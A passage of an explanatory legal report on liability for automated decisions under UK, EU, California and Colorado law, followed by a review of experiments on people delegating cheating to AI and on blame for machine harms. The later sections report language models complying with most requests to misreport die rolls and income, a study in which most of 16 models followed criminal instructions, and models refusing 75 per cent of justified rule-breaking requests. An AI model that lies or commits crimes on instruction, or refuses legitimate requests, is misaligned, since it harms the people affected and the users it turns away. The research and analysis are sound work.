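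The statement is more lenient towards developers of general-purpose models than towards deployers. Neither Google in the Munich case nor OpenAI in the Georgia case was only a developer, because each built the model and also ran the service. The distinction would matter more if a newspaper built its own summary tool on OpenAI's model, and the newspaper would then be the more likely defendant.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour. In 2024, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whether that came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Schneier concludes that the law should treat such software as the agent of whoever deploys it. Strictly speaking, a legal agent is a person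 or firm, but the tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as one to reach its decision.

The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but it may be influential. In *AA v Persons Unknown*, a High Court judge adopted the analysis in the Taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication. Still, ordinary law may not cope as well as the Taskforce expects. Even if the statement explains which test of causation applies, the evidence needed to apply it may be missing when a system is opaque, as the Law Commission warned.

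The protection of general-purpose developers from liability for unforeseeable uses is also open to criticism, because it leaves the deployer accountable for a model it may be unable to inspect or retrain. The more general a model is, the more easily its developer can say that it did not foresee a particular use. Whether a use counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly courts describe it. OpenAI could not have foreseen a false story about Walters specifically, but its warnings show that it knew its model could produce false stories. In *Garcia*, the allegation that Google's staff had already studied the dangers of such chatbots would make it hard for Google to rely on this protection.

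Defamation may be the hardest area to predict. English law does not normally require proof that the main publisher was careless, so OpenAI's "industry-leading" efforts would help it less than they did in Georgia. But a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and Tedone thinks that would be difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement. She also considers who publishes an AI-generated statement to be one of the hardest questions in this area. Even if a court decided that the company does, chatbot answers vary from user to user and usually reach one person at a time, so a hundred users could each receive a slightly different accusation and the victim might be able to find only one.

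## Laws of the EU, California and Colorado on the source of a rule

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects ordinary English law to handle unpredictable software, but legislators in the EU, California and Colorado have written new statutes and had to decide which software each would cover. The EU's AI Act mainly covers systems whose rules nobody wrote out, while the EU's new product liability directive covers nearly all software. California has barred defendants from using one defense. Colorado divides fault for discrimination between the company that sells a decision tool and the company that uses it.

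A single refused loan shows how the four laws differ. Suppose a bank's software rejects a self-employed woman with uneven income, and she suspects that it disadvantages women. The bank could have obtained the software in any of these ways:

- Its staff wrote a points table, and a program adds up the points and rejects everyone below a cut-off.
- A vendor trained a model on past loans, each marked repaid or defaulted.
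- The bank told a general-purpose language model to read each application, reject the poor risks and give a short reason.

### What it means to "infer"

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others, which it classes as high-risk. Euronews (2025) lists assessing loan applications, analysing CVs and marking school exams among the high-risk uses. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. None of these duties apply to software that is not an "AI system", however much harm it could do.

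Article 3(1) gives several features of an AI system, and the decisive one is that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The important words are "how to", because every program turns inputs into outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) connect those words with the stage at which people build the system. The bank's staff worked out how the points table would turn an application into a score, whereas the vendor's model learned how to do this in training. It makes no difference if the vendor froze the model afterwards, because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt once it is in use.

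Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A points table that staff devised themselves is an example. The Commission says the excluded programs involve no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage.

Robodebt would therefore have fallen outside the Act, despite the harm it did.

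### Expert systems and logistic regression

Recital 12 of the Act names both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as ways to build a system that infers. The latter include expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that human experts supplied, so the Act does not divide software neatly into hand-written rules and learned policies. The European Commission gives early programs for medical diagnosis as an example of expert systems.

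An expert system for loans might contain 300 rules. One rule might treat income as uncertain if the applicant recently changed jobs, and another might treat uncertain income plus high rent as a poor risk. The program combines such rules until it reaches a conclusion. It would probably count as AI even though people wrote every rule, while the same logic written as a fixed sequence of instructions probably would not, even if it rejected exactly the same applicants.

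The Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to recognise one. At least some expert systems clearly count as AI, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives them their own category. Bodies that inspect high-risk systems must use the categories to specify which types they are competent to assess. Machine learning and generative AI have separate categories, so the list is close to the three sources in the loan example, but it does not include a simple points table.

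Logistic regression causes the opposite difficulty, because it is a learned policy that may fall outside the Act. It is an old statistical method and a standard one for credit scores. It adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. A very small version might be:

- z = −3 + 0.9 × (missed a payment) + 0.4 × (moved in the past year)
- probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

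Each bracket is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if not. The probability is 4.7 per cent for someone who neither missed a payment nor moved, 10.9 per cent for someone who only missed a payment, and 15.4 per cent for someone who did both. A computer finds the weights that best fit past loans. The bank could then round them to two points for a missed payment and one for a move, and a clerk could score applications by hand.

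If loan officers had agreed on an identical table in a meeting, Recital 12 would exclude it. That exclusion is harder to apply to the rounded regression, since people did not define its points "solely" by themselves. Two identical tables could therefore differ in legal status because of how the bank arrived at them.

The Commission appears to exclude regression anyway. It says the Act does not cover systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". It treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing.

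The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected when the Commission first published the guidelines. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the passage covers regression only as an aid to calculation. A later paragraph distinguishes making a system run more efficiently from adjusting how it makes decisions, and regression that decides about people does the latter. ICCL adds that, under recital 12, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling goes beyond basic data processing, and that a method's age should be irrelevant. The Commission kept these passages when it formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025.

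The Council's reading is more convincing for loans. Legislators deliberately put credit scoring on the high-risk list, and a general exception for logistic regression would remove many ordinary credit scores from it. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a bank that uses regression can at least cite the Commission's wording.

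### Later dates, and an exception for older systems

The high-risk rules should have applied from August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, just before the old deadline. The dates now in force are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists itself, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits;
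- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices.

Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Private banks have no such deadline, so a bank that installs the vendor's model in 2027 and never changes it could use it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules. Retraining on recent loans might count as a significant change, which would give the bank a legal reason to keep the old model even as changes in the economy make it less accurate.

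In the language-model version, the bank could take on the developer's duties, because the Act assigns them to a company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one. The original developer normally has to help by providing information and technical access. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that this obligation does not apply if the original developer expressly prohibited changing the system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a term would have to meet the developer's duties without much of the information it needed.

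### Product liability for software

The AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines. Compensation comes from other laws, including the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which imposes strict product liability on manufacturers. It defines software as a product regardless of how the software got its rules, and exempts only free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the bank could not avoid liability by arguing that it never sold its points table.

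The directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first enter commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers earlier products. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products introduced on that day under neither directive. The European Union corrected the date in May 2026.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must pass by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but national courts must still interpret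 existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The woman who was refused a loan would probably gain nothing from the directive anyway. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Lost money counts only if it results from one of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are programs that take actions for a user. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. If the refusal made the woman ill, she could try to claim for the illness. She would still have to show that the scoring tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect, a test that doesn't fit a wrong credit score well.

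### Where learning still matters

Although the directive covers hand-written and learned software alike, some of its rules will affect them differently in practice.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, as it might in a machine that keeps learning. For example, a household robot might be safe when it leaves the factory, then learn to move faster around its owner's kitchen and knock over a child. The court must consider the robot's ability to learn when deciding whether it was defective. The manufacturer also loses the defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Under the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

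The case is harder when a robot's software learns offline and the manufacturer cannot update it. The manufacturer could argue that the dangerous behaviour developed after the sale and was beyond its control. The injured person could answer that the defect was the robot's capacity to learn such behaviour, which it already had when it was sold.

Manufacturers also keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Lerch thought would hardly help with a coding error. With a learned model, the defence's reach depends largely on what "could be discovered" means. On a strict reading, it would almost never succeed, because a carmaker could in theory have found any particular misclassification by testing that exact scene. If the phrase means discoverable with a practical amount of testing, the defence might cover some very rare errors.

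The new directive narrows the defence by extending the relevant period until the manufacturer no longer controls the product. A company that can still send updates therefore has to keep up with research. States may also abolish the defence, at least for some products. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

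The rules on proof may matter more than either defence. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, if necessary in an understandable form, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that

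- proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and
- the missing element is nevertheless likely.

The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

Under the directive, the Key Largo claimants' difficulty in explaining why the car did not brake could have helped their case. This weakens any incentive to replace readable code with an opaque model, although a claimant who can't show that a defect is at least likely will still lose. The presumption does not require machine learning, so it could also help a claimant whose case involves millions of lines of hand-written code.

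A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may count as such rules once they apply. If so, someone injured by a learned system could rely on the developer's breach of those duties, but someone injured by a fixed formula could not, because the Act imposes no duties on the formula's author.

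The directive also treats shared fault differently from the law applied in the Tesla case. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Under the directive, Tesla would have owed the victims all of their compensatory damages instead of a third, and could at most have tried to recover a share from the driver.

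### The defence that California barred

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI is almost the same as the EU's, including the word "infer", so it probably excludes the points table, though nobody could seriously claim that a points table had acted on its own.

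The law is mostly preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. Its main example was Air Canada, which tried the defence in Canada and lost.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as banning all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Such evidence may be relevant to causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The committee thought the bill did not go that far, but the final statute still expressly protects all three kinds of evidence, in words close to the groups' own.

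California's prohibition is therefore narrow. A developer can't argue to a jury that nobody is liable because the model acted alone, but it can still argue that it tested the model thoroughly and could not have foreseen what happened. Much the same facts could support either argument. California bars something like Matthias's conclusion but lets defendants argue for most of his premises. A developer that took every reasonable precaution should still win a negligence case.

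The statute probably has its clearest effect when a jury apportions fault. A defendant may blame "any other person or entity", which presumably does not include the software. The jury can divide fault among the bank, the vendor and the company behind the language model, but it can't assign a share to the model and leave the victim to bear that part of the loss.

The statute does not give the rejected applicant a claim. She would have to bring one under another law, such as a ban on discrimination, and prove every element of that claim.

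### Colorado covers hand-written rules too

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), xAI sued to stop it, and the US Department of Justice joined the lawsuit in April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk says this date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time. The act requires the attorney general to adopt the rules by that date, but its section on dates contains no such condition. The attorney general published draft rules in August.

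The replacement regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" for a decision about a person. The output can be a score, a ranking or a recommendation. National Law Review notes that the statute avoids the term "artificial intelligence". The definition doesn't require learning or inference, so it covers the bank's points table if a program applies it. The output must also materially influence a decision in an area such as lending, hiring, housing or public benefits, and an automatic rejection does.

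One of the act's exceptions also depends on the source of the rule. The act excludes a spreadsheet if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning or a language model. If a loan officer uses a simple spreadsheet to add up points and then makes the decision herself, the spreadsheet is probably exempt. It would lose that exemption if a learned model supplied the score, even if the officer's role stayed the same.

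Colorado's law gives duties to both the developer that sells a tool and the deployer that uses it. The developer must tell its customers the tool's intended uses and known limits, and the kinds of data used for training, "to the extent known". The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. After a refusal, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the technology played. According to Davis Polk, the 2024 law would also have required the principal reasons for the decision. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons, and Colorado will accept a lender's federal notice if it also contains what the state requires.

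The rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the original evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output, and not simply default to that output. The reviewer can read those factors off the points table, but someone has to estimate them for the vendor's model. A reviewer who relied only on a language model's written reason might not meet the standard, because that reason may not describe what produced the decision.

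### How Colorado divides fault

The act creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people and review decisions. But people can sue the developer as well as the deployer under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. This should spare claimants some of the argument in *Mobley* about whether a vendor is its customers' agent. The court divides fault according to each company's part in the violation.

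Suppose the applicant wins $90,000, and the court puts 60 per cent of the fault on the vendor and 40 per cent on the bank. The vendor owes $54,000 and the bank $36,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, she may recover only the bank's share, because the act does not make each company liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does.

A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The vendor of a loan-scoring model can hardly deny intending it to score loans, but the company behind a general-purpose language model can protect itself by not marketing the model for lending. If a bank used the model for lending anyway, the bank would probably be the only defendant.

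The two companies also can't undo this division by contract, because the act voids any clause in which one promises to cover damages the other owes for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A large vendor therefore cannot make small banks pay for its mistakes, though both can still buy insurance. Under the act, using such technology is also no excuse for breaking any other law. This provision resembles California's rule but also covers hand-written rules.

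### One refused loan under four laws

The table assumes that each law applies where the bank operates and that the bank began using the tool after the law's start date.

| Law | Points table by the bank's staff | Model trained by a vendor | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not covered | High-risk, though plain logistic regression is in dispute | High-risk; the bank probably takes on the developer's duties |
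| EU product liability directive | Covered as software, but a refused loan is not compensable harm | Same | Same |
| California section 1714.46 | Probably not covered; the defence would be implausible anyway | Neither company can argue that the model acted alone | Neither company can argue that the model acted alone |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered; the bank is the only possible defendant | Covered; court divides fault between vendor and bank | Covered; mostly the bank, unless the model's developer offered it for lending |

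The source of the rule matters most under the AI Act, where it determines whether the bank has any duties. In Colorado, the number of companies that helped supply the rule matters more than its source. If the bank had trained the model itself for its own use, it would be the only possible defendant, as it is with the points table.

The bank is in the weakest position when it relies on a language model. Both the AI Act and the Colorado act let the model's developer limit its responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses or not offering the model for them, and the English legal statement would probably protect the developer too. This protection is reasonable if the bank ignored a clear warning, but less reasonable if the developer's terms forbid using the model for lending and the developer knows that many banks do so anyway.

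### Should the law ask who wrote the rule?

The main argument for source-neutral law is that a wrongly refused loan does the same damage whether the rule behind the refusal came from a committee, a training run or a language model. Robodebt, which the AI Act would not have covered, is a good example.

A threshold based on a rule's source also gives companies a reason to choose software for its legal status. A bank might round a regression into a points table and claim that it no longer uses AI. The table may well be easier to check than a neural network, but the AI Act would not require anyone to check it.

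Neutral definitions also have a drawback, because they cover a great deal of harmless software. Colorado had to exclude 14 technologies by name, including spell-checkers, firewalls and calculators, and add a separate list of excluded decisions. One of those exceptions covers fraud prevention, so a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims, like the one at the start of this report, might fall outside the act even though the act lists public benefits among the areas it covers.

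The case for source-specific duties starts from the fact that some precautions make sense only for trained software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a warning from the US standards agency NIST that training data may change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and affect a system in ways that are hard to understand. A bank can examine a points table by reading it, but to learn as much about a trained model it needs test results for different groups, a record of the training data, and new tests after each retraining. A bank that uses a language model should also test again whenever the developer replaces the model. Without these results and records, a person harmed by a trained model lacks evidence that someone harmed by a points table could get by reading the table.

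These arguments are compatible if the source of a rule doesn't change who is accountable but does change what they must test and record. Colorado's law comes fairly close to this, because its duty to describe training data applies to every developer, but a developer that wrote its rules by hand has none to describe. The EU's product liability directive similarly eases the burden of proof where proof is difficult, whatever the reason. The AI Act could have imposed basic duties on all software that makes loan decisions, and added duties about training data only for software that learned from data. Instead, it uses the source as a threshold, so whether it covers software based on regression at all depends on whether regression "infers".

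European politicians are discussing whether to add liability rules specifically for AI. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one system. The parties allied with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member, arguing for AI accountability, said "we never call" an exploding phone charger innovative.

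But the product liability directive already covers exploding chargers and software that injures people. The refused loan is a better argument for a new law, because the woman can't get compensation for it under either the directive or the AI Act. If the new law used the AI Act's definition of AI, it could help her if the lender had used the vendor's model to refuse the loan, but not if it had used the points table.

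## An experiment on people who delegate cheating to machines

Someone at the bank had to decide whether to write a points table, train a model or give the applications to a language model. The law mostly takes that person's intentions as given, but people may ask for different things depending on how they have to give the instructions. A manager who would never write "reject women" into a table might accept a model trained on biased records, or tell a language model to cut losses.

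*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on petty cheating that tested something like this. It calls the person who gives an instruction the principal, and the person or program that carries it out the agent.

### Ten rolls of a die

In the die-roll task, a participant watches a die land on a screen, reports the number, and earns one US cent per point. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 gains four cents by lying. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Earlier research found that behavior in this task predicts real-world dishonesty such as fare-dodging.

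The first study divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The other three had to let a program report for them, and instructed it in different ways:

- by writing a rule for each outcome, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6";
- by choosing one of three sets of training data, in which the reports were honest, sometimes too high, or always 6;
- by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

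In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the last three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction they had to give. The table shows the share of participants who were honest. For the second study, the last three rows include only those who delegated.

| Who or what reported | Delegation compulsory | Delegation optional |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 95% |
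| Program with written rules | about 75% | about 75% |
| Program with chosen training data | 51% | 48% |
| Program with a dial | 12% | 16% |

The researchers expected people to be about as honest when writing rules as when reporting for themselves. Instead, about a quarter of the rule-writers wrote down a lie, so having to state a rule explicitly does not stop everyone from lying.

Köbis and colleagues counted every position on the dial except "maximize accuracy" as cheating, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent. They found almost exactly that rate of honesty. But their main results also held when they compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into categories, so the scoring alone does not explain the difference.

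The programs were also very simple. The program that used training data measured how far the reports in the chosen set differed from the actual rolls, then altered new reports by similar amounts. The dial program changed numbers at random until their total reached a target. The two studies therefore provide evidence about how people give instructions, but not about how modern machine learning behaves.

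### The moral cost of asking

In Köbis and colleagues' explanation of the results, people want the money but dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. To cheat with written rules, they have to spell out the lie, whereas with the dial they can ask for profit and leave the method to the program.

Later experiments used written instructions, and some participants were just as indirect. One wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. Another wrote more bluntly, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist not involved in the research, told the magazine that lying may damage people's self-image less when they only nudge someone else towards it.

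The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) also points out that writing six rules, picking a dataset and moving a slider are very different tasks. Any of those differences might have affected honesty.

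Their own experiment, with 788 people, therefore used only the dial. Half the participants could preview what the program would report at each position. If people cheat because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do, the preview should have made them more honest. It made no significant difference to their honesty, even though people used it. Those with a preview tried seven or eight positions on average, compared with about three for those without one.

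Changing the labels had a much larger effect. For half the participants, Engelmann and colleagues renamed the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The share who chose the most dishonest position fell from 31 to 20 per cent, and the share who chose the honest one rose from 11 to 30 per cent. These figures also make it unlikely that most people set the dial at random.

The dial therefore seems to have encouraged cheating mainly by giving it a respectable name, and much less by hiding how the dial worked. This supports only part of the moral-cost explanation. People were reluctant to ask for something called cheating, but willing to ask for "profit" even after seeing exactly which false numbers it would produce. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. That may help deployers catch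 mistakes, but on this evidence it would do little to stop a deployer who already wants the bad result.

A different kind of vagueness may also encourage cheating. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes a die-roll experiment in which a person or a machine checked participants' reports and could punish lies. Participants cheated more on average when the checking rules were ambiguous, but they were unsure whether they would be caught rather than what they had asked for.

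### Instructions in plain words

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write two short instructions for reporting die rolls, one for a human agent and one for a language-model chatbot. Afterwards the writers stated which numbers they had wanted the agent to report. By that measure, 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with written rules and far less than with the dial. Independent readers judged that 40 per cent did. Neither measure showed that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

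So people did not ask for more cheating because a language model would do the reporting, although they could have given it a goal as vague as the one on the dial. Perhaps having to write a sentence makes people think about what they are asking for. The comparison is loose, because these participants also reported rolls themselves and had watched videos of both honest and dishonest instructions.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. Another 975 people carried out the instructions without knowing whether the principal had written them for a human or a machine, and could earn up to 50 cents by matching what the principal wanted. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, received the same instructions. The human agents and GPT-4 nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial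 Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents obeyed 42 per cent of requests for full cheating, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4.

About 15 per cent of the instructions asked for full cheating, which meant reporting ten sixes. If 1,000 people each gave an instruction, about 150 would ask for this. Human agents would comply in about 63 of those cases and GPT-4 in about 140. Using GPT-4 instead of human agents would therefore more than double the number of fully dishonest reports, even with the same instructions.

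The last set of experiments used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. The 695 principals wanted machine agents to declare slightly less of the income than human agents (82.9 per cent against 85.0 per cent). When a principal wanted to declare nothing, 26 per cent of human agents and 61 per cent of machine agents complied.

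In the tax game, humans and machines declared the full income equally often after such a request, in 35 per cent of cases. But another 39 per cent of the humans declared part of it, which the machines rarely did. Many people apparently looked for a compromise between the principal's wishes and their own conscience.

Köbis and colleagues think the agents differ because a human finds it morally uncomfortable to cheat for someone else, and a machine does not. An organisation that replaces clerks with a language model could therefore lose an informal check on bad instructions. But that check is not very reliable. In Robodebt, two of the officials who first objected to income averaging accepted it within weeks.

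### Guardrails and newer models

The researchers also tested whether guardrails (short messages against dishonesty) would make language models refuse. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, and the third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the principal's instruction.

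Without these messages, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating in this version of the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations of message and position. The other three models, all newer, still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the principal's instruction.

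In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan notes that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban. That is true of someone working alone, but an employer could have its software add the ban to every request from its staff, much as the researchers did. The employer would have to foresee the particular kind of cheating, which is easy when the concern is false income figures and much harder when staff use a general-purpose assistant.

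Developers have since replaced all four models, and nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll task on current ones. The compliance rates are therefore out of date, but the findings about what people ask for do not depend on them.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes giving 16 models criminal instructions that served a company's profits. Twelve followed them in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted included the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost always cheated at dice when asked, so a model that resists helping with a serious crime may still tell a small lie for a few cents.

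Newer models can also refuse too much. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. A developer that trained its models to refuse every request to break a rule would stop some cheats but also turn away people with good reasons.

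### What a deployer can be expected to know

The people who chose dishonest training data could not claim that the program's behaviour was unpredictable, as Matthias's responsibility gap requires. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each dataset would do, the most common answers were right. Indirect instructions made people less honest without making the outcome hard to foresee, so they give a deployer little defence. If anything, a deployer that lets staff steer a claims model with a slider marked "savings" should expect some of them to set it too high.

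Nils Köbis says in the interview that users remain responsible when they encourage wrongdoing, even subtly, and that developers are responsible if a system lacks basic safeguards. He also blames interfaces that invite vague orders, and suggests that areas such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement should limit instructions that state only a goal. That limit would regulate the form of the instruction, whereas the AI Act focuses on how the system works out its outputs.

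Deployers also choose which system to buy. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals agents' past die-roll reports and let them pick one. Principals preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company that picks a pricing tool because of its unusually high profits may be doing something similar, although it might not know how the tool makes them.

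That uncertainty about intent is a problem for courts. A rule that turns every 2 into a 6 nearly proves that whoever wrote it meant to cheat. But Rahwan says that a log of someone telling a machine to "maximize my profit" does not show whether they had an innocent goal or were indirectly telling it to cheat. Their intent would matter under the test in *Quoine*, which considers the programmer's state of mind, but much less in a disparate impact claim like Mobley's.

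Still, a die-roll task is very different from the work of a benefits agency. The most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents, and no particular person lost by it. Participants acted alone and for their own bonus, without a manager, a lawyer or an auditor. In an agency, colleagues might stop one another from giving a bad instruction, or each might assume that somebody else had checked it. Nobody in the experiments faced a complaint or a lawsuit. That risk might deter people from cheating, or it might make a vague instruction more attractive as cover. The experiments also did not test whether onlookers would blame a person less for cheating through a machine, though other researchers have studied this.

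Moral discomfort can restrain only people who think they are doing something wrong. Some of the officials behind Robodebt sincerely believed automatic averaging was nothing new, and Fox wrote out his search terms for the humanities grants without apparent embarrassment. Having to write an explicit rule would probably not have changed what any of them asked for.

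## Experiments on how people assign blame for machine harms

Several groups of researchers have asked thousands of people whom they blame when a machine causes harm. Most used vignettes, short invented stories followed by questions about who was at fault. The answers could matter in American courts, where juries often divide fault in percentages, as one did between Tesla and the driver of one of its cars.

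These experiments only indirectly test whether the source of a rule affects blame. The researchers changed who had programmed a machine, how much it decided for itself, or what the story called it. None of them ran a direct test, such as describing the same wrongly stopped benefit payment to three groups and telling one that officials wrote a points table, another that training produced the scores, and the third that a language model judged the file.

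### Who programmed the car, and who chose the crime

McManus and Rutchick (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, came fairly close to testing whether the source of a decision rule changes whom people hold responsible. They described a fatal crash and varied whether the person at the wheel was driving an ordinary car or sitting in an automated one, and whether the manufacturer or the owner had programmed the automated car. These differences changed how responsible people thought the owner was. McManus and Rutchick took this as evidence that people hold someone responsible for what that person controls and actively does. But somebody had programmed the car in both automated versions, so the experiment varied who wrote the rule and did not compare a written rule with a learned one.

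In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado kept the harm the same and varied how much an AI decided. About 160 British and American participants read that an AI had hacked into bank accounts and caused financial losses. They rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

| What the user did | What the AI chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
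|---|---|---|---|
| Told it to make money by hacking banks | Nothing | 87 | 47 |
| Told it to make money | The method | 50 | 74 |
| Gave no such instruction | The goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The user received most of the blame only after specifying the method. But a user who orders a hack, unlike one who asks for money, has also asked for a crime, so the blame may reflect the crime rather than the source of the rule. The experiment does not show how harshly people would judge someone who specified a method in full and believed it was lawful, as some of the officials behind Robodebt did. The second and third rows make a cleaner comparison because the user is innocent in both. The AI has much more freedom in the third row, yet blame hardly changed.

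Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, participants gave the person 94 points of blame and the AI about 26. An AI that made the same decision had received 74, so participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice.

In another version, the AI's developer had either skipped its security tests or ignored a warning from them. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both cases. Their ratings of the user fell compared with the earlier experiment, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. Blame for a user who had only asked for money also dropped, from 50 to 28, when the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, even though participants did not have to divide a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for these experiments,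 so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop. If splitting the AI does reduce blame, a defendant could benefit merely by describing an AI system as several components.

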